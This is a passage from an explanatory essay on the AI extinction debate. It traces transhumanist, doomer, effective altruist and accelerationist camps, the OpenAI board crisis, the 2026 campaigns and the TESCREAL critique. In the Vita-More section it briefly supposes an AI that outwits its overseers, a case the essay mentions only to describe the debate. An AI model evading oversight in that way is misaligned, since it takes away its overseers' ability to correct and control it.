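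More and Vita-More got plain answers when they asked whether the danger was limited to present methods and what to do about cheats. Nobody plainly answered More's question about why different AIs would all turn on humanity, or Voss's claim about consciousness. Sandberg admitted that the layers would eventually fail, and never said how many would be enough. Apart from that admission, nobody seems to have given up anything they believed at the start. Yudkowsky had become more pessimistic from watching the AI industry, and his hopes for enhanced humans were not new.

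### How people received it

The news site Decrypt reported a sharp divide among transhumanists over AGI. The four debaters did disagree sharply about what to do next, but Sandberg took Yudkowsky's proposed treaty seriously, and Yudkowsky would welcome the mind uploading Sandberg favors.

Giulio Prisco's review for Mindplex is openly partisan, and he told readers that he was "not a detached observer". He missed the live event and reviewed the edited video. He enjoyed it as an Extropian revival, with the same people discussing the same questions as in the late 1990s. But he sets Yudkowsky against "other participants" who favour layered safety and fear the consequences of not building AI. This merges Sandberg's position with More's and omits Sandberg's concession that the layers fail.

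Prisco also writes that Yudkowsky "remains skeptical" about people augmenting their own brains or merging with AI. Yudkowsky does reject merging, but the quotations in Stellar Moments show that enhancing people is the only route he has some hope for. Prisco treats enhancement and merging as a single idea, and so leaves out the nearest thing to common ground in the debate.

Vita-More accused Yudkowsky of absolutist thinking. The website of her Human+ AI Project makes the same case, calling the paperclip machine and the black box weak foundations because these metaphors assume rigid goals and leave out the feedback and oversight that shape real systems. The complaint about rigid goals overlooks what Yudkowsky told her panel about an AI with a thousand objectives. The complaint about feedback is stronger, since feedback does change how AI systems behave, but he would ask whether it still works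 on a system that can outwit its overseers. He also allowed exceptions for uploads and perhaps for some very different technology, so the charge of absolutism fits his book's title better than his remarks.

The project plans another discussion, with Vita-More, More, Voss, Ben Goertzel, Gregory Stock and others. Its topics include machines that learn what people want by cooperating with them, and "bounded-range optimization", apparently a way to keep an AI from pursuing a goal without limit. The second topic would return to More's unanswered question to Yudkowsky about satisficing, but the announcement does not name Yudkowsky.

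More is now less confident that AI will deliver soon. In a recorded conversation, he told Prisco that regulation and culture usually slow the spread of new technology at first. Prisco used to find the Extropians' timetables unrealistic but now expects rapid progress. More's doubts are about timing, and he is no closer to Yudkowsky on whether AGI would be lethal.

Yudkowsky went on to hold a $10,000 debate with an anonymous AI director, which Shapira (2026) discusses in *Eliezer Yudkowsky Post-Debate Reaction, Elon's New Frenemy*. Shapira also lists two of Yudkowsky's new essays, one of them titled "Only Law Can Prevent Extinction". In August, Yudkowsky debated Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who had worked at several AI laboratories. They began with an exercise that would have helped the January panel. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) records that they took turns stating beliefs the other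 might reject, while the listener held a hand low for slight disagreement and high for strong disagreement. Irving strongly disagreed with Yudkowsky's first statement, that aligning a superintelligence is "kind of beyond the reach of current human institutions".

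## How did the quarrel reach the technology industry and politics?

Some of the laboratories that employed Irving got early funding and part of their purpose from people who had learned about superintelligence in transhumanist circles. The laboratories' fiercest critics came from the same circles, and a few donors funded both the laboratories and the critics.

### Founders and funders

Peter Thiel, who co-founded PayPal, was one of those donors and gave money to the Singularity Institute. Xataka's *Racionalistas, altruistas eficaces y aceleracionistas* reports that DeepMind found Thiel, its first investor, at a conference held by people around Yudkowsky. The conference was the institute's 2010 Singularity Summit. Shane Legg, who had argued with Yudkowsky about safety two years earlier, went there with Demis Hassabis to raise money for DeepMind, their new company.

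Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, has also supported both sides. According to The New Republic's *The Heavy Price of Longtermism*, he, Thiel and Elon Musk took an interest in Bostrom's ideas about existential risk. Tallinn became a major donor to Bostrom's institute at Oxford and co-founded a centre on the same subject at Cambridge in 2012. But he also invested in DeepMind and led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021.

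OpenAI began in 2015, partly out of distrust of Google, which had bought DeepMind the year before. OpenAI's backers, including Musk, were afraid of Google controlling AI, according to a guide to the AI camps by the news agency AFP, on Africanews. In February 2023 OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, wrote that Yudkowsky had done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else, because he had interested many people in it, helped DeepMind get funded, and been "critical in the decision to start openai". Altman was probably teasing a critic, but his claim about DeepMind fits the record.

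It's easy to overstate these links. Neural networks took off after 2012 because fast chips had become cheap and training data plentiful, and Google was already investing in them before it bought DeepMind. Without the Singularity Institute, somebody would almost certainly still have tried to build AGI, though perhaps a little later and with less talk of extinction.

The doomers later found richer donors in effective altruism, a movement that began in Oxford around 2009. Its followers try to calculate how to do the most good, and at first they gave mainly to causes such as malaria nets. New Humanist's *A dangerous calculation* reports that Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife gave more than $1 billion to causes linked to the movement. Some of the movement's philosophers had concluded that preventing extinction would help the most people, if future generations count. People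 could accept this argument without wanting to live for a thousand years, so the fear of AGI spread to some who had never been transhumanists.

### Effective accelerationism

In May 2022 Guillaume Verdon, then known on Twitter only as Beff Jezos, announced effective accelerationism (e/acc), which he described as a product of the "tech Twitter schizosphere". Three other pseudonymous writers helped to launch it, and its name parodied effective altruism. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* reports that several readers asked what e/acc was. *Forbes* revealed Verdon's identity in December 2023. According to Lonsdale's *Ep 76*, he had led work on quantum deep learning at Google X before he founded Extropic, which designs a new kind of computer hardware.

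Mindplex's *At All Costs* (2024) notes that Verdon describes the movement as a "memetic virus", an idea that spreads from mind to mind. Investors such as Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan helped spread it by adding "e/acc" to their Twitter profiles. Many people who added it probably meant only that they liked technology and disliked regulation, but Verdon also had a theory.

Verdon's argument in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* starts from the physicist Jeremy England's account of how life could have begun. England proposed that when energy keeps flowing through matter, the matter can rearrange itself to absorb more of that energy and release more of it as heat. Verdon thinks living things are very good at this, and that intelligence helps them find new sources of energy. He regards capitalism as a form of intelligence too, because firms and states compete for resources much as organisms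 do, and markets direct resources to the useful ones. He concludes that people should speed up the whole process, which he calls following the "will of the universe".

Even if England is right that matter has a certain tendency, it doesn't follow that people should promote it. A reader made this point in a comment on Verdon's essay by imagining a doctor who won't treat a woman's cancer, believing that the universe wills her body to feed younger living things.

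Energy use is also a poor measure of anything people value. The Earth absorbs roughly 6,000 times as much power from the Sun as humanity uses, and nearly all of it becomes waste heat, whether it falls on a city or on bare rock. Verdon writes of converting energy to "utility", but no one can work out from thermodynamics what is useful or to whom.

Verdon has a better argument from biology. The statistician Ronald Fisher's theorem says that a population's average fitness rises faster when its members differ more in fitness. Verdon infers that many companies trying different things will do better than a regulator with one plan. This is reasonable for most products, but natural selection works by removing failures, and some members of the population must survive. If 100 companies each had an independent 1% chance of building something that killed everyone, the chance that at least one would do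 so would be about 63%.

Verdon avoids this problem by assuming that the risk is tiny. Émile Torres, in Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, quotes him as giving an existential catastrophe from AGI a "zero or near zero probability". Verdon's case for building AGI without restraint depends much more on that estimate than on the physics, which does not support the estimate.

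### How transhumanist is it?

Verdon credits the idea of capitalism as an intelligence to Nick Land, a British philosopher who wrote about it in the 1990s. Land saw capitalism as a force with its own direction, which would use people to create artificial superintelligence and then do without them. Science and Culture's *“Accelerating” Toward a Post-Human Future, and Loving It* (2026) discusses the philosopher Vincent Lê's essay on Land, which also appears as QOSHE's *The no-human future* (2026). Lê thinks today's accelerationists have moved far from Land, who wanted to attack human vanity by reminding people that they will die and that none of their values will survive.

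Verdon is much more cheerful than Land. He wants consciousness to spread to the stars, and he tells readers not to worry about intelligent machines that feel nothing, because evolution would favour conscious ones. Bostrom had feared that evolution might favour the unconscious ones, leaving a "Disneyland without children". But Verdon agrees with Land that the future need not belong to humans, which puts him close to the successionists.

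The word "accelerationism" has other uses. Some left-wing writers want to speed up automation to free people from work, and some white supremacists want to hasten the collapse of society. Neither group has had much to do with the quarrel over AGI.

Max More thinks e/acc owes a lot to the Extropians and hasn't admitted it. In late 2024 he announced an essay on the movement in a newsletter titled "Should You Take Experimental Life Extension Drugs?". In his summary on the Lifeboat Foundation website, he says e/acc's founders misdescribe how it differs from transhumanism, and he criticises their instruction to follow the will of the universe. He still judged e/acc "more right than wrong".

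Verdon is wrong to think transhumanists are loyal to biological life. The Extropians were discussing mind uploading thirty years before e/acc existed, and many of them looked forward to leaving their bodies behind.

The main difference is that transhumanists start with individuals, who they think should be free to choose how to live longer or think more clearly, while Verdon starts with civilisation and wants it to grow. If developing AI quickly would produce the largest civilisation but developing it slowly would cure ageing sooner, Verdon would have a reason to choose speed, and More would have a reason to wait. More proposes "long/acc", or longevity accelerationism, which puts life extension first.

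Not every old Extropian sees a conflict. In *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good*, Giulio Prisco agreed that people should align themselves with the will of the universe, though he expects that explaining life and consciousness will require new physics. One of his readers liked most of e/acc's goals but rejected the label because of a dislike of utilitarianism, the view that total well-being is what matters. That reader had noticed the same difference, since a movement that cares only about a total may sacrifice individuals to increase it.

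### The pause letter and the call for airstrikes

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Max Tegmark, who heads the institute, organised the letter, and thousands of people signed it, including Musk. No leading laboratory paused, and Musk announced his own AI company in July.

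Yudkowsky didn't sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. A week later, in *Time*, he called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exception for governments or armed forces. Under his proposal, governments would limit the computing power anyone could use to train an AI, lower that limit as methods improved, and be willing to destroy an illegal data centre from the air. Within days, a reporter asked the White House press secretary about Yudkowsky's warning that everyone on Earth would die, and people in the room laughed.

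The airstrikes got most of the attention, but Yudkowsky's essay also considered an exception closer to the transhumanists' hopes. He wrote that, if he could write the law as he liked, he might allow researchers to train AI only on biology problems, without text from the internet and without letting it learn to talk or plan. He would have dropped this exception at once if it complicated the ban. It resembles David Wood's proposal to keep using limited AI for medicine while delaying superintelligence.

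Marc Andreessen became the best-known voice on the other side that year. In June he wrote that AI "will not destroy the world, and in fact may save it", and in October he published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto". Xataka notes that he lists existential risk and technology ethics among the "enemies". He also recommends thinkers including Beff Jezos, Land and Ray Kurzweil. Unlike Land, he wants far more people, perhaps 50 billion, on Earth and other planets.

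Andreessen argues that slowing AI down causes deaths that AI would have prevented, and he calls this "a form of murder". This is a much harsher version of the third step of More's argument, that delay causes deaths. If it is murder to delay a machine that would have saved people, it must be at least as bad to build one that kills them. Andreessen's accusation therefore works only against opponents who agree with him that AI is nearly harmless, which the doomers deny.

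### Was the OpenAI crisis a fight between the two camps?

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. He returned within five days, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. According to Truthdig, the media framed this as a fight between effective altruists, who wanted to slow the development of AGI, and accelerationists, who won. AFP's guide still calls the dismissal a "coup" led by "safety-focused colleagues".

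Some evidence supports this account. Two of the four directors who voted to dismiss Altman, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had links to effective altruism. A third, Ilya Sutskever, co-led OpenAI's research on aligning superintelligence. Toner had recently annoyed Altman by co-writing a paper that compared OpenAI's caution unfavourably with Anthropic's. Over that weekend, the board chose Emmett Shear, who had publicly favoured slowing AI down, as interim chief executive.

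But the board gave another reason, that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. Shear said the directors had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated the removal for OpenAI, concluded in March 2024 that trust had broken down and that the decision did not come from concerns about product safety or the pace of development.

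WilmerHale was working for OpenAI, which Altman was running again, and the company published only a summary of the findings. Even so, the directors who lost their seats have given a similar account. Toner said in 2024 that the board had learned about ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that Altman had given it inaccurate information about safety procedures on several occasions. Sutskever testified in 2025 that he had written a 52-page memo for the other directors, accusing Altman of lying and of setting his executives against one another. Adam D'Angelo, head of the website Quora, cast the fourth vote against Altman but kept his seat, which doesn't fit the story of a winning side clearing out its enemies.

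Safety is relevant, because a board can't check how a company handles danger if the chief executive misleads it. But someone as hopeful about AGI as More could also have objected to being misled and voted with the board. Altman was also an odd hero for e/acc, because six months earlier he had signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

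The story of two camps had consequences whether or not it was accurate. Torres wrote that Altman's return gave the accelerationists a burst of momentum. Some effective altruists feared it would hurt their reputation as badly as the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX had. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been the movement's most famous donor before he was convicted of fraud.

### From Silicon Valley to Washington

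In 2024 Musk, Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz backed Donald Trump for president. Science and Culture, following Lê, says that Andreessen changed sides because he thought the Democratic government was trying to dictate terms to the technology industry. His ally David Sacks, another investor, became the White House's adviser on AI.

By September 2026 so many groups had joined the argument that news organisations were publishing guides to it. eNCA's *Doomers and boosters* (2026), which republishes AFP's guide, describes "warring camps -- and a cautious middle". AFP's doomers include Dario Amodei, the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Tegmark and, "further outside the industry", Yudkowsky. Its accelerationists include Andreessen, Sacks, Tan and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia. The guide places OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon in the middle.

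The American broadcaster NPR divided people more finely later that month in a guide that appeared as TPR's *The AI safety debate is confusing*. These are its main groups, apart from one that regards AI as a powerful but normal technology:

| Group | Some leading figures | Main concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Effective accelerationists and the "tech right" | Andreessen, Horowitz, Sacks, Greg Brockman of OpenAI | Growth, medical progress, staying ahead of China |
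| Populist right | Steve Bannon, Tucker Carlson | Jobs, the power of technology companies, children, religion |
| Safetyists | Hinton, Daniel Kokotajlo | Extinction and loss of control |
| Effective altruists | Holden Karnofsky, Yudkowsky, Amodei | Future generations, paying for safety research |
| AI ethics | Timnit Gebru | Bias, surveillance, the treatment of workers |

Neither NPR's guide nor AFP's classifies individuals reliably. NPR distinguishes effective altruists, who mostly provide money, from safetyists, who do research and campaign. Yudkowsky fits the description of a safetyist, but NPR lists him with the effective altruists. AFP treats Amodei as the doomers' main representative inside the industry, although he rejects doomer scenarios and his company builds some of the most advanced AI. Yudkowsky is the only person on AFP's list of doomers who became known among the Extropians.

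Some of Yudkowsky's demands now have powerful supporters. NPR published its guide after the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who accused the AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Amodei and other heads of AI companies then called for slower development, and Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to ban superintelligence.

Sanders, a socialist, appeared that month at a conference in Washington with Bannon, Trump's former strategist. Both want tight restrictions on AI, but they disagree about China. Sanders wants a treaty with China to prevent an arms race, while Bannon wants to cut it off from American AI technology altogether. Bannon's policy would make a treaty harder to reach, since China would have less reason to accept inspections from a country trying to keep it behind.

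### Money and votes

The accelerationists organised for the American elections of November 2026 through a network called Leading the Future. Gage (2026) reports in *The AI factions* that Andreessen and Horowitz each gave it $25 million and Brockman and his wife gave another $25 million. Its supporters say that AI will bring abundance, that regulation protects established companies and helps China, and that one federal law should override state laws.

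Gage counts $72.3 million in spending by political groups focused on AI, with $44.4 million from groups that want AI restrained and $27.9 million from the tech right. Two populist groups campaigned against 11 candidates, and all 11 lost. Voters also went against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballots on data centres. In an exit poll, 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote.

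These results are bad for Andreessen, but they don't show that voters agree with Yudkowsky. Campaigners tend to pick opponents who look beatable, so a record of 11 out of 11 is weaker evidence than it seems. A person can vote against a data centre because of noise, water or electricity bills without thinking about extinction. The exit poll also combined AI with data centres, so the two worries can't be separated.

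### What happened to the argument about death?

Yudkowsky's side of the old quarrel has reached national politics almost unchanged. Coxon, Hinton and Kokotajlo all warn that AI could kill people on an enormous scale, much as he did on the mailing lists. Less of More's side has carried over. Accelerationists still say that AI will save lives, and medical advances come first in NPR's list of the benefits they expect. But they usually mean better treatments for disease, and they rarely argue in public that everyone now alive is dying of old age and that AGI is the best way to avoid that death.

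They argue much more about who will have power. AFP reports that they accuse doomers of being a front for companies that want regulation to crush their rivals. Dossier's *AI Doomers Don’t Want to Stop AI. They Want to Control It*, a hostile opinion piece, broadens the charge. It claims that hard-line doomers would like to halt AI but, failing that, want a few approved allies in San Francisco to be in charge, and that Anthropic offers a commercial version of the same thing. The charge has some force against Anthropic, which could profit from rules that small competitors can't afford to follow, but none against Yudkowsky's main proposal, which would stop Anthropic's work along with everyone else's. A person's motives for warning about a danger also don't determine whether the danger is real.

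The change of subject makes political sense because a senator can promise to protect jobs or beat China by the next election, but can't promise a cure for ageing by then, and many voters would find the idea strange. The change also makes Wood's strategy less promising. Progress against ageing, such as extending the lives of old mice, might persuade a transhumanist who is afraid of dying to wait for AGI, but it would give Sacks no reason to let China catch up.

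The older argument still surfaces. On 19 November 2026 Nick Bostrom explained his calculations on *The a16z Show*, the podcast of Andreessen and Horowitz's firm. According to IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans*, he said a life expectancy of 1,200 to 1,400 years might be "a quite conservative lower bound". Jan Kulveit had predicted that people would use Bostrom's paper to argue for speed, and an accelerationist investor's podcast is a likely place for that to begin. But the news report was fairer than Kulveit feared. Although its headline gave the 1,400 years, it noted that there was no clinical evidence for the figure and that in Bostrom's models it is sometimes better to pause before putting AGI into wide use.

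## Are the two camps one ideology?

Bostrom's appearance on an accelerationist investor's podcast is less surprising if doomers and accelerationists have more in common than they admit. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her research on bias in AI, and Émile Torres place both camps in a single family of ideas. Gebru and Torres made this argument in a 2024 paper and called the family TESCREAL, after seven movements:

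- Transhumanism
- Extropianism
- Singularitarianism, the belief that superhuman AI is coming and will transform everything
- Cosmism, in a modern form that hopes to spread minds through the universe
- Rationalism, the outlook of the community around LessWrong
- Effective altruism
- Longtermism, the view that our effects on the distant future matter enormously

Their evidence is that these movements share founders, funders and a vision of a posthuman future, and grew out of twentieth-century eugenics.

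In an essay for Truthdig, Torres illustrates the thesis with an imaginary map of ideologies, five feet by five feet. Accelerationism and effective altruism are about an inch apart on the map, and AI ethics, Gebru's field, is about three feet from both. Torres calls the quarrel between the two camps a "family dispute".

If this is right, doomers and accelerationists both want a posthuman future and disagree only about how and when to reach it. Their dispute then leaves out people who don't want that future. Humanity+'s January 2026 debate fits this description, since all four speakers hoped that people would become more than human. Gebru and Torres would rather nobody tried to build AGI, and they urge researchers to work instead on systems with defined tasks, for which engineers can develop safety protocols.

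Calling the camps "one ideology" could mean that they share an origin, beliefs or a policy. The evidence for a shared origin is by far the strongest.

### Common origin

Several of the links are individual people. Yudkowsky was on the Extropians' mailing list before he founded LessWrong, and Bostrom was on the same list before he worked at an Oxford institute that later shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism. Torres, in *Skeptical of the TESCREAL acronym*, adds that Toby Ord, a co-founder of effective altruism, had already defended transhumanism in an article with Bostrom and taken a job at Bostrom's institute.

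Transhumanists were comparing causes by how much good they would do, to raise money for their own, before effective altruists became known for it. *Effective Altruism* (Gleiberman 2023), a University of Antwerp working paper, quotes a 2002 appeal by the Singularity Institute: "Is there anywhere else where a small donation would do more good?" In 2006 Aubrey de Grey argued that curing ageing would add more years of healthy life than feeding the starving.

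Gleiberman finds two versions of the appeal, one in which new technologies would save lives and another in which donors would protect future generations from the dangers of those technologies. The first is recognisably Max More's case for AGI and the second the doomers' case against it, and Bostrom made both cases in 2003.

Torres goes further and claims that all the other movements came out of Extropianism or depended crucially on it. That is too strong for effective altruism, which also drew on people with no interest in living for ever. The philosopher Peter Singer argued in 1972 that people in rich countries must help the starving, and two former hedge fund analysts founded GiveWell in 2007 to find out which charities worked. Effective accelerationism also has mixed origins. Verdon named his company Extropic, but he took his main ideas from Jeremy England and Nick Land, neither of whom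 came from the Extropians.

Torres also challenges sceptics to explain the race to build AGI without mentioning all seven movements. Cosmism looks easy to leave out. Ben Goertzel published his *Cosmist Manifesto* in 2010, the year DeepMind was founded, and DeepMind's founders could get the money they needed from Peter Thiel without Goertzel's cosmology.

### Was the concern with safety a disguise?

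Gleiberman calls effective altruism a "Trojan horse for transhumanism" and argues that transhumanists took up safety partly as a tactic. By admitting the dangers of AI and biotechnology themselves, they could disarm critics while still calling for the same technologies. The best evidence is a 2002 strategy document in which James Hughes advised transhumanists to reject their "elitist anarcho-capitalist roots" and support government action to make new technologies safe, effective and fairly distributed.

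The document shows that Hughes wanted transhumanism to be more respectable, but it can't explain where the fear of AGI came from. Bostrom was already urging precautions in December 1998, on the Extropians' list. Yudkowsky later abandoned his plan to build a superintelligence and now wants governments to forbid it, so his warnings are unlikely to be a way of promoting it. Gleiberman's suspicion fits some AI companies better, since they warn that AGI could cause extinction while working to build it.

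Gleiberman describes a plan, but in Torres's *Truthdig* essay effective altruists changed their minds, turning from poverty to AI because they came to give moral weight to future people. Ord's earlier work with Bostrom gives Gleiberman some support, but it shows only that one founder had transhumanist interests from the start, not that the people buying malaria nets were providing cover for him.

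### The charge of eugenics

Gebru and Torres argue that the movement to build AGI inherited its values from Anglo-American eugenics, and with them racism, sexism and prejudice against disabled people. Some evidence supports this. Torres's 2023 Truthdig article, *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, points out that the biologist Julian Huxley, an early transhumanist, was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. It also quotes Bostrom's worry that humanity might become "less brainy but more fertile" if less intelligent people had more children. Eugenicists of Huxley's generation had the same worry. Bostrom, however, thought other developments would overtake any such trend.

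Torres also uncovered an old message to the Extropians' list in which Bostrom used a racial slur and claimed that black people are less intelligent than white people. Bostrom apologised in 2023 and repudiated the message. Torres objects that Bostrom did not withdraw the claim about intelligence.

Some eugenic ideas did survive among the Extropians, but it is much less clear that the wish for AGI came from those ideas. At a Dartmouth College workshop in 1956, more than thirty years before More and Bell started their magazine, computer scientists set out to reproduce human intelligence in machines. To show that eugenics led to the pursuit of AGI, Gebru and Torres would need evidence of what those researchers wanted as well as what Bostrom later wrote.

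The charge also applies unevenly to the two camps. Yudkowsky wants cleverer humans as an alternative to AGI. One way to get them is embryo selection, which, unlike training a neural network, involves choosing which children are born. A couple choosing among their own embryos is very different from a government sterilising people against their will, but both rank possible people by intelligence. On this point a doomer is more open to criticism than an accelerationist who only wants to build machines.

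Some effective altruists have applied the same method to the critics. In *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant said the aim was to show critics that ideas they take for left-wing common sense have often belonged to the right for centuries, but conceded that the exercise might work better as "a bit of a sophisticated troll". It does make a fair point, though. Right-wing origins wouldn't refute Gebru's objections to AGI, just as eugenicist origins don't show that Yudkowsky is wrong about whether AGI would kill people.

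### Common belief

The best evidence that the two camps share beliefs comes from the doomers. When someone on Twitter asked what to call people who were "e/acc" about everything except a few things such as nuclear and biological weapons, Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that the term was "doomer". Emmett Shear, briefly OpenAI's chief executive, described himself as a doomer who was "basically e/acc on literally everything" except building human-level AI.

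Even a critic of the thesis accepts part of it. Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, lists assumptions that Yudkowsky and Marc Andreessen share: human minds are not unique, the future will soon become very strange, AI will do much to determine it, and humanity's descendants should spread across the stars. Brennan compares the two men to Republicans and Democrats, who would look alike to a medieval peasant because both believe in elections and equality before the law. "Liberal democracy" is a useful name for what the parties share, but it doesn't help a voter choose between them.

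Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the beliefs as holding all of them. Many effective altruists fear AI without wanting to become posthuman. In 2023, Torres defined a "TESCREAList" as anyone linked to more than one of the seven movements, which would include a LessWrong reader who gives to malaria charities. Torres now also requires a belief that people ought to create posthumans. This partly answers Brennan's objection, but it makes the claim that TESCREALists share a vision true by definition, because the definition now excludes anyone who doesn't share it.

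Torres also calls the core of the family libertarian and says that nearly everyone in Silicon Valley is a transhumanist. A LessWrong reader guessed that 5–10% of adults there were. Neither cites a survey. Internal surveys of the World Transhumanist Association, which then had about 2,000 members, found that over 40% were technoprogressives and only about 20% libertarians, according to a text from the French Protestant parish EPUdF Auteuil (2023). Those surveys date from the 2000s, and libertarians may have preferred More's Extropy Institute. Torres could also reply that libertarian investors have had far more influence on AI than the association's members.

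Hughes, the leading American technoprogressive, has particular reason to object to the label because it groups him with the investors he campaigns against. He and Eli Sennesh, a researcher at Vanderbilt University, wrote a reply with "Conspiracy Theories" in its title, and they were still arguing their case on Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times* (2025).

The French technoprogressives reply more mildly. *Transhumanism and AI toward prosperity or extinction*, which its author wrote for the French Transhumanist Association, says the analysis is "not entirely unfounded". It agrees that transhumanists began the study of AI safety, and explains this by saying that plans for humanity's future are worthless if humanity dies out. But it calls the grouping a "caricature" that lets critics condemn many schools of thought without answering any of them. It distinguishes five transhumanist positions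 on AI:

1. The risk of extinction is low.
2. The risk is high but worth taking.
3. Machines should succeed humanity.
4. Technology should advance as fast as possible.
5. Advanced AI should be slowed or stopped.

People have moved between these positions while their hopes stayed much the same. Yudkowsky went from the fourth to the fifth. The French article puts Bostrom in the fifth, but his 2026 paper recommends getting to AGI quickly and pausing before release, which puts him closer to the second. This supports Torres, because it shows that people can share a vision of the future and still take opposing positions on AGI. It also means that sharing the vision is a poor guide to what someone wants done.

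Torres replies that the differences are minor and attributes the hostility to "the narcissism of small differences", the tendency of similar people to exaggerate what divides them. In Torres's view, the only significant difference between Yudkowsky and Verdon is that Yudkowsky wants superintelligence to have human values, and so wants to pause development until that is possible. But Yudkowsky thinks this difference decides whether eight billion people die, and for someone who believes that, agreement on everything else hardly matters.

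The shared vision might still affect what people are willing to do. Torres cites Yudkowsky's reply to a question about how many people could be allowed to die to prevent AGI. He said there should be enough survivors to rebuild the population, because then "there's still a chance of reaching the stars someday". Someone who cared nothing for space would also prefer a war with survivors to extinction, so Yudkowsky's policy doesn't depend on wanting to reach the stars. But his answer does show that he was thinking about space when he weighed the deaths, and people who expected to die under the policy could reasonably want a say in it.

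### Who has no seat?

The complaint about exclusion was more accurate in 2023 than it is now. Then, people who had met through transhumanist circles, or had read one another's work, did much to set the terms of the argument about extinction. By late 2026, Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon and many local voters had joined the wider argument about AI, and they could oppose data centres without a theory of posthumanity. Many researchers who fear AI also have no background in transhumanism. According to the French article, this is probably true of most experts in AI safety.

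Exclusion can also happen through the choice of questions. *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations* describes an "up wing" tradition, now influential in the technology industry and the American government, that treats technology as a way out of political disputes. On this view, arguing about wages seems to have little point if a superintelligence is going to end poverty. Doomers and accelerationists can both think this way, but Hughes doesn't, since he wants publicly owned AGI and a universal basic income.

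### Common policy

On much of what governments do, the two camps do want similar things. Yudkowsky and More both think that slow drug approval kills people, and Torres notes that many longtermists oppose regulation except where AI and a few other dangerous technologies are concerned. On AGI itself they want opposite things, and there Torres is closer to Yudkowsky than either of them is to Verdon:

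| Question | Verdon | Yudkowsky | Torres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should posthuman beings eventually exist? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Should they spread through the galaxy? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Should companies build AGI now? | Yes | No | No |
| Should governments stop them? | No | Yes | Yes |

Yudkowsky agrees with Verdon on the first two questions in the table and with Torres on the last two. Torres's map puts the two camps an inch apart because it is based on the first two questions. A map based on the last two would put Yudkowsky next to Torres. The first map makes sense for a historian of ideas, but a legislator voting on a ban would need the second.

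In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) make a similar case about two other camps, researchers who work on AI's present harms and those who work on alignment. Both groups distrust technology companies and support strong regulation. Members of each group also disagree among themselves, for instance about whether intelligence can be measured and how much developers control the technology's course. Bristow and colleagues warn that sorting everyone into two hostile groups makes allies harder to notice. Gebru and Yudkowsky may be an example, since the race he fears would end if every company followed her advice to build AI for defined tasks.

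Yudkowsky and Torres would still disagree about what comes afterwards. Yudkowsky wants superintelligence once people know how to make it safe, while Torres, according to Brennan, supports a moratorium on AI research that might be permanent. Brennan asks how anyone would enforce such a moratorium without threatening military force, which Torres condemns in Yudkowsky's treaty. Enforcement is a harder problem for Torres than for Yudkowsky, because a permanent ban is harder to maintain than a temporary one.
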